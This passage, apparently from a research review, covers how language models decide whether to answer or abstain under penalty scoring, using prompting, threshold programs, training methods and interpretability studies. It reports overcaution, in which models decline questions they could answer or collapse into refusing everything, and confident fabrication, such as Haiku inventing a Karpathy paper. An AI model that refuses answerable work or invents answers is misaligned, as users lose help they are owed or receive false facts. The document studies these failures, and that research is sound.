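One test of this idea used prompt chaining, which divides the task into separate requests. The model first answers the question without seeing the penalty. In response to a second prompt, it states its confidence in that answer. A third prompt contains the confidence and the payoffs, and the model decides whether to answer. At a penalty of 8, chaining raised GPT-4o's average score on GPQA from −3.21 to −0.05 points per question. The average for all six models rose from −3.47 to −1.31. Listing the same steps in a single prompt did not consistently improve scores.

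Chaining also made the models much more likely to write out an expected-value calculation. Without one, a model can be too cautious as well. In one example, a model with a confidence of 0.95 and a penalty of 8 concluded that the possible loss outweighed the gain. The expected return from answering was 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55, so it should have answered.

Chaining lowered the models' average score on all three sets when a right answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost 1. Under that scoring, a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 1/9, or about 0.11. A blind guess among four options has a 0.25 chance of being right, so a model should answer every question, but the models still declined some. At a penalty of 8, the average GPQA score with chaining remained well below 0, the score for refusing every question.

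Moon tested this more directly on 50 questions. Each prompt gave the model its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct, and the scoring rule. The model then chose whether to answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, for example, the model should answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. If it is 95%, the model should answer at both thresholds.

Moon measured how much the higher threshold reduced the chance of giving the answer in cases where it should have changed the decision, then subtracted the reduction in cases where it should not have. A model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 versions averaged 0.037. When Moon removed the actual question and answer, the average rose to 0.182, and the Tulu 3 versions reached 0.30 to 0.51. The models in Wu and colleagues' experiment also handled the decision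 better when it didn't involve a real question.

The released OLMo 3 did adjust a little. It was equally likely to give or withhold an answer at a stated probability of 0.55 when t was 0.5, and at 0.68 when t was 0.9. Its practical threshold therefore moved by 0.13 when it should have moved by 0.40. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 are harder to interpret because their decisions depended about as much on their own judgement of the answer as on the probability in the prompt, possibly because they did not treat that probability as reliable.

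Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on this test and Phi-4 scored 0.31, although Moon used only 20 questions for each. Both responded to a stated probability, but with the "I abstain" line their abstention rose by only about 3 points between 0.5 and 0.9. Evidently, a model can compare two numbers it is given and still respond only weakly when it has to supply one of them itself.

### Leaving the comparison to a program

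If the model has a usable confidence signal but doesn't apply the threshold, a program can apply it instead. This guarantees that a question declined at a low threshold is also declined at a higher one, provided the answers and their confidence signals stay the same.

Moon took the answers that the models gave when the prompt forbade abstaining, and used a program to return only those whose recalibrated P(True) exceeded t. The table compares the program's choices with the models' own decisions under the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 versions. The last column shows the program's advantage in points per question, with a correct answer worth 1 point.

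| Threshold t | Penalty L | Program: coverage | Program: accuracy | Line: coverage | Line: accuracy | Program's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 46% | 71% | 7% | 82% | 0.134 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 17% | 82% | 9% | 84% | 0.016 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 4% | 89% | 8% | 81% | 0.063 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the program did better for all 12 versions, mainly because it answered many questions that the models had declined for no good reason. Its advantage at 0.75 could be due to chance. At 0.9 the advantage was statistically detectable, but changing the grades of about three replies per version would have removed it.

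The program also had the advantage of learning the relation between P(True) and accuracy from other questions in the same test. Its results were mixed when the labels came from a different dataset. With labels from TriviaQA and a threshold of 0.75, it scored about 0.28 points per question less on PopQA than the "I abstain" line, which needs no labelled data. With labels from PopQA and a threshold of 0.5, it beat the line on TriviaQA by about 0.21 points per question.

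It is less clear whether the models chose badly among the questions they could have answered. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.83, so it was informative. When Moon compared the models' decisions without the line to a ranking by P(True) at the same coverage, the models declined slightly more right answers on average than the ranking did. But the direction of the difference varied across the 12 versions, and the difference changed with the grading method, so Moon treats the comparison as fragile.

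Wang and colleagues applied the threshold to stated confidence without recalibrating it. In the scores they report, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, the program raised all ten models' scores. GPT-5-mini went from −0.54 to −0.09, and GPT-5-nano from −0.69 to −0.004. None got above 0, so declining every question, which scores 0, would have done better. The models' stated confidence was too inflated for penalties this high. On GPQA Diamond, where the models were right much more often, nine of the ten scored above 0 with the same method.

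Wang and colleagues also measured how often each model's decision matched its stated confidence. At the high penalties, the two matched 62% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12% for DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning, but Gemini scored lower (−0.78 against −0.61). An overconfident model that answers everything can look consistent, because its stated confidence is often above even a high threshold. Acting in line with stated confidence is part of compliance, but it improves the score only if that confidence is reasonably accurate.

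If a model's confidence is more informative than its decisions to answer or abstain suggest, ranking its answers by stated confidence can work better than a carefully written prompt. Zong and colleagues compared this ranking with the I-CALM prompt at equal coverage on PopQA. Ranking separated right from wrong answers better for GPT-5 mini, but I-CALM did better for the other two models. Much of the 28.7% average improvement they report for I-CALM comes from Llama 3 8B, where the gain was 78%.

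### Training on stated thresholds

Moon also tried to train the released OLMo 3 7B to comply. The training data presented 2,276 TriviaQA questions with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The target was an answer when recalibrated P(True) exceeded the threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise. Every question also appeared with no rule and, separately, with an instruction never to abstain. In both cases the target was always an answer.

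The trained model answered 31% of test questions at a threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.9. At thresholds it had not seen in training, it answered 17% at 0.3, 4% at 0.6 and 1% at 0.75. It fails the coverage check because it answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5. Only 3.3% of the training questions at 0.9 had an answer as their target, so the model may have learned two separate response patterns, one of them close to always abstaining, without learning how its answering should depend on the threshold.

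A second version, trained at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, did much better. Its coverage fell from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and 0.1% of questions had reversals, compared with 14.6% for the earlier version. It scored above 0 at the untrained thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, but not at 0.75. It still failed a test that Moon had fixed beforehand, which required its decisions at an untrained threshold to match the training rule for that threshold more closely than the rule for a neighbouring one. The test measured how precisely the model had learned the rule, so failing it doesn't rule out compliance with other probabilities. Moon trained this version only once and with 50% more examples, so the extra thresholds may not be the only reason for the improvement.

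Both versions' behaviour depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With the 0.75 threshold still in the prompt, adding a request for a short reply raised coverage to over 90%. When Moon expressed the rule as penalties of 1, 3 and 4 points, neither version became steadily more cautious as the penalty grew.

Training OLMo 3 to state its confidence also worked poorly. Two of the three trained copies gave a confidence of 29% for about 99% of answers, which is useless for deciding which answers to give. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. At a penalty of 3, a program that used Qwen's trained confidence to decide whether to answer scored 0.074 points per question, and Qwen scored 0.088 when trained to make that decision itself. Each of these results comes from a single training run, but together they show that the failure on OLMo 3 doesn't apply to every model.

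### Why do frontier models appear to respond more?

The four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' *Nature* study abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but still lost points at high penalties. Moon gave the same prompts to the four released small models on 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. None abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75. Moon also cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which large models abstained more as an instructed threshold rose.

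The scores alone are a misleading measure of this difference. At a penalty of 3, OLMo 3 scored −0.36 points per question, close to GPT-5's −0.31 on the original SimpleQA. But OLMo 3 declined 88% of the questions, and all 24 answers it gave were wrong.

One possible reason is that larger models are better at applying a threshold. In Moon's test with a stated probability, the larger model responded more in each of three families. OLMo 2 scored 0.01 at 7 billion parameters and 0.25 at 32 billion, and Qwen3 scored 0.15 at 8 billion and 0.46 at 14 billion. But all of these models are much smaller than frontier systems, and the better scores didn't carry over to decisions about their own answers, so this can be only part of the explanation.

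Frontier models also usually reason before they reply, so they can estimate a probability and compare it with the threshold. But reasoning doesn't reliably lead models to do this. The reasoning version of OLMo 3 abstained on 35% of questions at a threshold of 0.75 and 38% at 0.9, a difference that could be chance. In Wu and colleagues' tests on GPQA, the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also needed prompt chaining. At a penalty of 8, chaining raised o3-mini's score from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.41 to −0.23.

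The form of the prompt may also matter. Kalai and colleagues state the threshold in the prompt, while RiskEval and I-CALM give only the points, so a model has to work out the threshold. GPT-5 responded to a stated threshold, and GPT-5 mini barely responded to a hundredfold change in the penalty. The models and questions differed as well as the prompts, so these results don't show whether the prompt made the difference. Moon's small models ignored stated thresholds, so stating the threshold is not enough, but it could still help a model that can use it.

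## What inside a model makes it decline?

A reply of "I don't know" can have several causes. Suppose a model declines to give the exact birthday of a little-known scientist. There are at least four possible explanations:

- The model computes some estimate of whether its answer would be right, and the estimate is too low.
- It doesn't recognise the name, and unrecognised names make it decline.
- It has learned that questions about exact dates are hard, so it declines most of them.
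- The prompt encourages abstaining, and the model abstains whatever the question.

Asking other questions can distinguish these explanations. A model that assesses its own knowledge should answer if it has learned the date, however obscure the scientist. A model that decides by the person's name should answer questions about famous people even when it never learned the fact in question. A model that follows a rule about types of question should decline even dates it knows well, such as Einstein's birthday, and another model with the same rule should decline the same questions even if it knows different facts. If only the prompt matters, rewording it should change how many questions the model declines, but the declined questions should be no harder for the model than the rest.

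More than one explanation can be true. Moon found that prompt wording strongly affects how often small models decline, but it can't explain why a model declines one question and answers the next under the same prompt.

### Does confidence predict abstention?

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested the self-assessment explanation in four phases. They used GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-Next-80B and a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 model, none of which reasoned before answering. They excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so the results describe models that abstain fairly readily.

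In phase 1, the models answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions, converted to multiple choice with four answers and no option to abstain. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen answer and recalibrated it with temperature scaling. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right.

Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, abstaining. GPT-4o was told that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. It abstained on 56.6% of them. When its phase 1 confidence was 10 percentage points higher, it was about 12 points less likely to abstain. At a confidence of 77%, it abstained half the time.

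A difficulty heuristic could produce a similar pattern, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. The researchers therefore compared confidence with three other predictors:

- difficulty, measured as GPT-4o's success rate over 20 runs with the options shuffled
- the question's topic and wording, summarised by ten numbers from a separate language model
- how closely text from Wikipedia matched the question.

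For GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these, and difficulty added almost nothing once the analysis included confidence. In Gemma, difficulty still had a clear effect of its own. The ten numbers also captured only 23% of the variation in the questions' content, so the analysis may not have controlled for a heuristic based on finer details. None of the three predictors directly measured how familiar the names were.

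Confidence was the strongest predictor of abstention, but far from a complete one. On a scale where 0 means no better than predicting the average abstention rate and 1 means perfect prediction, confidence alone scored 0.106 for GPT-4o, and all the predictors together scored 0.139. The abstentions were also not very useful. Accuracy among the answers GPT-4o gave rose only to 69.1%. Assuming the answers it did give were unchanged from phase 1, about 60% of those it withheld would have been right.

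### Changing the activations

Phase 3 tested cause and effect, but only in Gemma. Kumaran and colleagues took 25 questions on which Gemma's best answer was much more probable than abstaining, and 25 on which the gap was small. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups did not differ in accuracy. The researchers subtracted one group's average activations from the other's to get a steering vector, a list of numbers they could add to the activations on new questions to push the model in one direction.

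On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained 28% of the time without steering. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Gemma's answers were right 59.2% of the time under the low-confidence steering and 53.7% of the time under the high-confidence steering. The extra answers it gave under the high-confidence steering were therefore right about 51% of the time, not much less often than those it gave under the low-confidence steering.

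The experiment shows that something in these activations controls abstention, but it may not be an estimate of correctness. Kumaran and colleagues built the vector from prompts that already offered abstention, and they chose the questions partly by how likely the model was to abstain. The vector may therefore encode a tendency to pick option 5. They used these prompts because a steering vector should come from the setting where it will be applied.

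The paper's statistical analysis attributes 67% of the effect to a shift in probability from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how confidence leads to abstention. The 67% figure is less informative than it looks because Gemma always gave its most probable option, so moving enough probability away from option 5, the abstention option, makes it answer by definition. Using a vector from phase 1, when there was no option 5, would be a stronger test.

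### Setting the threshold

In phase 4, the researchers prompted the models to estimate their chance of being right without writing it down, and to answer only if that chance was above a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. A model that follows this rule should need 40 percentage points more confidence to answer when the threshold rises from 50% to 90%. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the researchers' fitted curves.

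| Model | Abstention in phase 2 | Confidence at which it abstained half the time in phase 2 | Rise in confidence needed (ideal: 40 points) | Rise in threshold that takes abstention from 20% to 80% (ideal: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 77% | 22 points | 86 points |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 44% | 68% | 27 points | 81 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 74% | 38 points | 109 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 38% | 61 points | 46 points |

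All four models responded to the threshold, unlike most of Moon's small models. DeepSeek's figure of 38 points is almost ideal, but it applied the rule loosely. At a fixed confidence, even raising the threshold from 0% to 100% would not raise its abstention rate from 20% to 80%. GPT-4o was too cautious at most thresholds. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%.

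The wording of the prompt mattered here too. Gemma hardly abstained with the prompt used for GPT-4o, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's figures therefore show what it can do with a favourable prompt.

Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model, in a separate prompt, to rate its phase 1 answer on a ten-level scale from "no chance" to "almost certain". This rating was worse than the recalibrated probability at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 against 0.63 to 0.75. Adding the rating to the probability still improved the prediction of abstention in all four models, so abstention evidently depends on more than the best available estimate of correctness.

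Gemma's activations just before its answer contained information about whether it would abstain that neither measure of confidence captured. The researchers could not identify what this information was. A probe trained on the same activations to detect right answers did not improve predictions of abstention that already used both measures. The results therefore support a modest version of self-assessment, in which abstention partly follows confidence, even when that confidence is misplaced.

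### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Studies of models' internals give more direct evidence about names. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity that respond to a recognisable concept, and traced how some features strengthen or suppress others.

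When they asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. When they gave it the start of a sentence about Batkin's sport without the chat format, it completed the sentence with "pickleball". The difference comes from later training, which teaches the model to decline in conversation. Lindsey and colleagues describe the mechanism as follows:

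1. The chat format activates "can't answer" features, whatever the question. Declining is the default.
2. An unfamiliar name activates other features that strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the features in the first two steps, so the model answers.

When Lindsey and colleagues boosted the "known answer" features for Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing the same features for Jordan sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than normal activity. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

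This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but cannot recall the fact requested. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. It declined the same question about Josh Batson, one of the researchers who ran the study. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the "known" features, which suppressed the default. When the researchers turned these features down far enough, Haiku declined the Karpathy question too.

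The features respond to the name, while the threshold rule depends on the probability that a particular answer is right. Models usually know more facts about famous people, so familiarity is still a useful guide, but it fails on obscure facts about them.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar signals in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features responded almost only to one group, across all four types. One "unknown" feature responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Strengthening this feature made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and removing its direction from the model's parameters made the model decline much less often.

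The same feature also changed how Gemma retrieved facts. Components called attention heads copy information from one word to another, and some copy facts from a name to the place where the answer will appear. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made these heads draw less on the name, so an unfamiliar name makes the model more likely to refuse and also less able to recall facts.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, and the same features controlled refusals in the version trained for chat. The model apparently learned to recognise names during pretraining, and later training then linked that recognition to declining. Among questions that the chat models answered, a separate feature distinguished right answers from wrong ones before the answer began, with an AUROC of 0.73. The models therefore gave wrong answers even though some information about the coming errors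 was already present inside them.

### Later tests of the recognition signal

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) confirms that models distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names, but finds that this does not always make them decline. It tested twelve models from four families on real and invented Polish names. Probes could separate real from invented names in every family, yet only Gemma-4-12B declined questions without special prompting. Qwen3-14B confidently made up answers to questions about obscure Poles.

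Brzezinka then steered Gemma-4-12B along a single direction for familiarity. Steering one way raised the refusal rate for well-known names from 24% to 100%, and steering the other way lowered the rate for unknown names from 73% to 0%. This extends the earlier result to a newer model. But without steering, the familiarity score barely predicted which unfamiliar names Gemma would decline to answer about, so something else must also contribute to refusals.

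*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result for Gemma 2 2B, one of the models Ferrando and colleagues used. A probe separated real from invented entities perfectly, but adding the difference between the two groups' average activations made the model invent more answers instead of declining. A direction based on words that typically begin a refusal was nearly at right angles to the directions that detected invented entities. Amplifying a feature for unfamiliar names by up to 50 times had no effect on refusals.

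The two sets of results may differ because of where and how strongly the researchers intervened. Ferrando and colleagues chose the features that worked best across all entity types, mostly from the middle layers, and added very large vectors to the activations for the name and for the tokens after the question. Galeone and colleagues amplified a feature from a late layer.

Recognition can also be wrong. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14–20% of invented names as specific people. If similar false recognition suppresses the default of declining, a model may answer a question about someone who doesn't exist.

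### Monkeys that opt out

Psychologists have faced the same problem with animals. In a 2001 experiment by Robert Hampton, rhesus monkeys saw an image and had to pick it out after a delay. On some trials, they could skip the test and get a less attractive food. As *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes, they skipped more tests after long delays, when their memory was worse.

A monkey could decline tests selectively by learning that tests after long delays rarely earn a reward, which would be a difficulty heuristic. Hampton compared tests that the monkeys chose with tests that they had to take. Accuracy fell with the delay on the compulsory tests, but stayed high even after long delays on the tests they chose. A rule based only on the delay can't explain this difference, because it would not pick out the trials on which a monkey remembered the image. Later experiments by Smith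 and others varied the task. According to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, monkeys also tended to decline when the experimenters had shown them no image.

These results suggest that the monkeys responded to the state of their memory, though not necessarily by thinking about it. The philosopher Peter Carruthers and others argue that a weak memory or belief can itself make an animal less inclined to act on it. If the reward for opting out is then more attractive, the animal opts out. On this account, the animal needs beliefs and desires of different strengths, but no belief about its own mind. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* describes the mechanisms as still actively disputed.

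Some controls from this research have counterparts in the model studies:

| Control | Explanation that it tests | Use with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Compare free and forced answers at equal difficulty | Declining by type of question | Kumaran and colleagues did this by statistical adjustment |
| Offer the choice before the possible answers appear | Abstention winning only because every listed answer is weak | Kumaran and colleagues listed abstention beside the answers |
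| Change what the subject knows but keep the question the same | Declining by type of question or by its wording | Kumaran and colleagues did not do this |
| Ask for an unknown fact about a familiar name | Declining by name | Lindsey and colleagues did this in the Karpathy example |
| Change the internal signal directly | Confidence or familiarity accompanying abstention without causing it | Kumaran, Ferrando, Brzezinka and their colleagues did this, each in a few models at most |

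*Working Memory in the Prefrontal Cortex* describes experiments by Tanaka and Funahashi in which monkeys accepted or declined a memory test before they could respond to it. With a language model, researchers could probably also change what the model knows. They could teach it one new fact about an obscure person and see whether it begins to answer questions about that fact while still declining others about the same person. Neither the name nor the type of question could explain such a difference.

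Carruthers' argument applies easily to Kumaran and colleagues' second phase. When none of the four answers is very probable, the model can choose option 5, abstaining, without representing its own reliability. Their best evidence that it does represent its reliability is the separate rating, in which the model judges an answer labelled as its own. They regard this as consistent with self-evaluation but not as proof. A further control would present the same answer as someone else's. If that rating predicted abstention equally well, there would be no need to suppose that the model was judging itself as well as the answer.

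## Can training teach a model when to decline?

Training can make a model decline questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, learned in its later training to decline questions about people it doesn't recognise. Training a model to decline the right questions is harder, because the training signal then has to depend on the model's own chance of answering correctly.

### Labelling questions "I don't know"

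Early methods used supervised fine-tuning. In R-Tuning (Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the developer uses a model's wrong answers to identify what it appears not to know, then makes "I don't know" the target reply to those questions. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt this method in *TruthRL* to compare it with their own. They drew 256 replies to each training question and, if none was correct, replaced the reference answer with "I don't know". They then trained the model to imitate the resulting answers.

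When Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory, this training reduced wrong answers from 61% to 11% of questions, averaged over four factual test sets. But correct answers also fell, from 23% to 10%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model trained this way solved only 2.4% of the problems, down from 83% before training, and declined 91%.

The labels have two weaknesses. A question that the model answers correctly only once in 256 attempts keeps its ordinary answer as the target, even though guessing at that success rate loses points on average at any penalty above about 0.004. The labels also describe the model as it was before training. Fine-tuning changes what a model can recall, so the model may become able to answer a question whose target is still "I don't know". Wei and colleagues found signs of this when they added the same labels to their reinforcement learning, giving the model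 a point for declining a question labelled as unknown. Its score on one test set fell from 37 to 33 points per hundred questions. They attribute the drop to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changed.

### Three outcomes

Reinforcement learning scores the replies that the model produces during training, so it doesn't need fixed targets. The studies described here mostly use versions of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several replies to the same question, scores them and subtracts the group's average from each score. Training makes replies with above-average scores more probable and those with below-average scores less probable.

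TruthRL gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, which is the points rule with a penalty of 1. Suppose eight replies to a question include two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions. The average score is (2 − 4)/8 = −0.25. Relative to this average, a right answer scores 1.25, an abstention 0.25 and a wrong answer −0.75, so training makes right answers and abstentions more likely. If five replies are right, one is wrong and two are abstentions, the average is 0.5. An abstention then scores −0.5 relative to the average, so training makes it less likely.

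With C correct and W wrong replies, the group's average is below 0 when C < L × W, which is the same as

C/(C + W) < L/(1 + L).

Training makes abstention more probable when the share of the model's own attempts that are correct is below the threshold t. The attempts come from the current model, so this comparison stays up to date as the model changes. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the average score of the attempts is never below the 0 earned by abstaining, so training never makes abstention more probable.

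Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved documents. The table shows results on CRAG's test questions. The accuracy-only reward treats an abstention as a wrong answer.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Points per 100 questions at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 15.2 |
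| Accuracy-only reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| Three-outcome reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

Training with the three-outcome reward produced 3.7 fewer correct answers per hundred questions than training with the accuracy-only reward, but also about 20 fewer errors. Averaged over all four test sets, it produced 7.8 fewer correct answers and 29 fewer errors. At a penalty of 1, the benefit of fewer errors far outweighs the loss of correct answers.

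Wei and colleagues also tried giving half a point for declining during training. That model scored 34.7, and they conclude that a neutral reward of 0 gives the best balance. However, they tested all the models with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, which matches the neutral reward. Giving half a point for declining raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 0.5 to 0.75. If the test also gives half a point for declining, the model trained with that reward scores 51.6 and the model trained with the neutral reward scores 49.2. The best reward therefore depends on how serious errors will be when the model is used.

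### When a model stops answering

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a separate copy of a model for each of several penalties, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. Their first experiment used Qwen3-1.7B and 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, the model solved 84% of the test puzzles and got almost all the others wrong. With a penalty of 1, it solved 77.5%, declined 19.5% and got about 3% wrong.

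At a penalty of 10, the model was declining 97% of the easier puzzles after 80 of the 312 training steps, but only 10% by step 300. At a penalty of 20, it ended up declining everything, which scores 0. When Mohamadi and colleagues used a penalty of 20 to mark the copy trained at 10, it scored 0.56 points per puzzle, so training at 20 had failed to reach a much better policy that was available.

The way GRPO uses rewards helps explain this. Early in training, the model solves too few puzzles to reach the threshold of 0.95, so declining almost always scores better than answering. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, each scores 0, the same as the group average, so the model gets no signal to start answering again. It also gets no more practice at solving the puzzles.

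A model that always answers can also get stuck doing so. Terven and colleagues point out that under their scoring, where a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, raising the threshold t lowers the score of every answer by the same amount. Training subtracts the group's average score, which cancels this change if every response in the group is an answer. The threshold therefore affects training only in groups that contain both answers and abstentions.

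Declining almost everything is sometimes close to the right policy. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on medical exam questions, the copy trained with a penalty of 10 for wrong answers declined 99.6% of the test questions. At that penalty, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 0.91. The copy trained with a penalty of 5 answered only 7% of the questions and got 87% of those right, so this small model probably had few questions worth answering at a penalty of 10.

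### One model for every penalty?

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The scores in the last two columns are in points per problem and are calculated from the published rates.

| Training penalty | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 0.77 | −0.26 |
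| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

At both test penalties, the copy trained at that penalty scored best. The abstentions were also well chosen. There were 154 problems, out of 2,538, that the copy trained at a penalty of 1 usually declined. The copy trained without a penalty solved only 34% of these, compared with 88% overall. At high penalties, extra caution adds little. Compared with the copy trained at 5, the one trained at 10 gave up 19 correct answers per hundred problems to avoid 2.5 errors. About 88% of the answers it gave up were right, just below the 91% needed for answering to raise the expected score at a penalty of 10. The researchers used the same problems to choose which version of each copy to report, so the results may slightly overstate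 performance.

Training a separate copy of a model for each penalty is expensive, and a developer may not know how serious an error will be for each user. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore trained one model with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, chosen at random and stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 for the separate copies. A model trained at a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better.

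This happens because a model can earn a reasonable reward while ignoring the penalty stated in the prompt. If it behaves the same way at every penalty, its expected reward is the same as if the penalty were always 3.6. Training can settle on that simple policy before reaching one that responds to each penalty. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tried a similar reward with a threshold in the prompt, and Mohamadi and colleagues report that its model did not adapt to the threshold either.

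Terven and colleagues tested whether matching the reward to the stated threshold helps. They trained Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA questions with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 in the prompt. In one version the reward used the stated threshold, and in the other it always used 0.75. When they raised the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 on new questions, coverage fell by 2.0 percentage points in the first version and 2.2 in the second. Matching the reward improved the average score in two of three training runs and lowered it in the third, so the experiment doesn't show a reliable benefit.

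### Rewarding a stated confidence

Another approach is to train the model to state a probability and let a program compare it with the threshold. RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives a point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence, as in the Brier score. If the two parts have equal weight and the model states a confidence of q, then a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q² and a wrong one earns −q². If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

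p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q².

The model's expected score is highest when its stated confidence, q, equals its probability of being right, p, and the score is then p². A model that is right 60% of the time scores 0.36 on average if it states a confidence of 0.6, and 0.27 if it states 0.9. It can also raise its average score by finding better answers, because p² rises with p.

A scoring rule is called proper if stating the true probability gives the highest expected score, and strictly proper if every other number gives a lower one. The RLCR reward is strictly proper, and it has a close connection to the threshold rule. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and declining earns 0. A model with a confidence of q answers at every threshold below q and declines at every threshold above it. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its points are:

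- **Right answer:** ∫₀^q (1 − t) dt = q − q²/2
- **Wrong answer:** ∫₀^q (−t) dt = −q²/2

These are exactly half of the RLCR rewards. Training with RLCR is therefore like preparing a model for a test whose threshold is chosen at random after the model states its confidence. In 1989, the statistician Mark Schervish proved the more general result that proper scoring rules for a yes-or-no outcome are averages of this kind, with different weights on the thresholds. A reward with a single penalty has only one threshold. At t = 0.75, confidences of 0.76 and 0.99 lead to the same decision, so the reward gives the model no reason to distinguish them.

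An even average over thresholds gives little weight to high penalties. Half of the thresholds are below 0.5, where the penalty is less than 1, and only a tenth are above 0.9, where it is more than 9. If a model states a confidence of 0.95 when its true chance of being right is 0.85, it loses only 0.01 of expected reward. But a program that relied on that figure at a penalty of 10 would answer and lose 0.65 points on average.

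*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) reports that Wu, Liu and colleagues also describe the Brier reward as an even average over thresholds, and propose a version that gives more weight to both extremes. Wu, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with strictly proper rewards. On SimpleQA, the trained model's calibration error was similar to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it knew far fewer answers. The transfer from mathematics to facts is impressive, but good calibration alone doesn't show that the model could pick out the answers worth giving, as the constant signals earlier showed.

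### CARE

Rodriguez and Rohrbach argue that rewards such as RLCR suit selective answering poorly because they judge each confidence separately and push it towards 1 or 0. In theory this is only partly right, since the pushes from right and wrong answers balance at the true probability. But Rodriguez and Rohrbach also found that the trained models used only a few round values, such as 0.8 and 0.9. This is a problem in practice because a cut-off can't separate answers that have the same confidence. If 6% of the answers with the highest stated confidence are wrong, no cut-off can meet a 5% error limit.

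Their method, CARE (Cross-question Abstention Reward Estimation), compares confidences across questions:

1. The model answers several questions many times and states a confidence for each answer. In the mathematics experiments, each set contained 384 answers.
2. For each of several limits on selective risk, a program finds the cut-off that lets through the most answers while staying within the limit.
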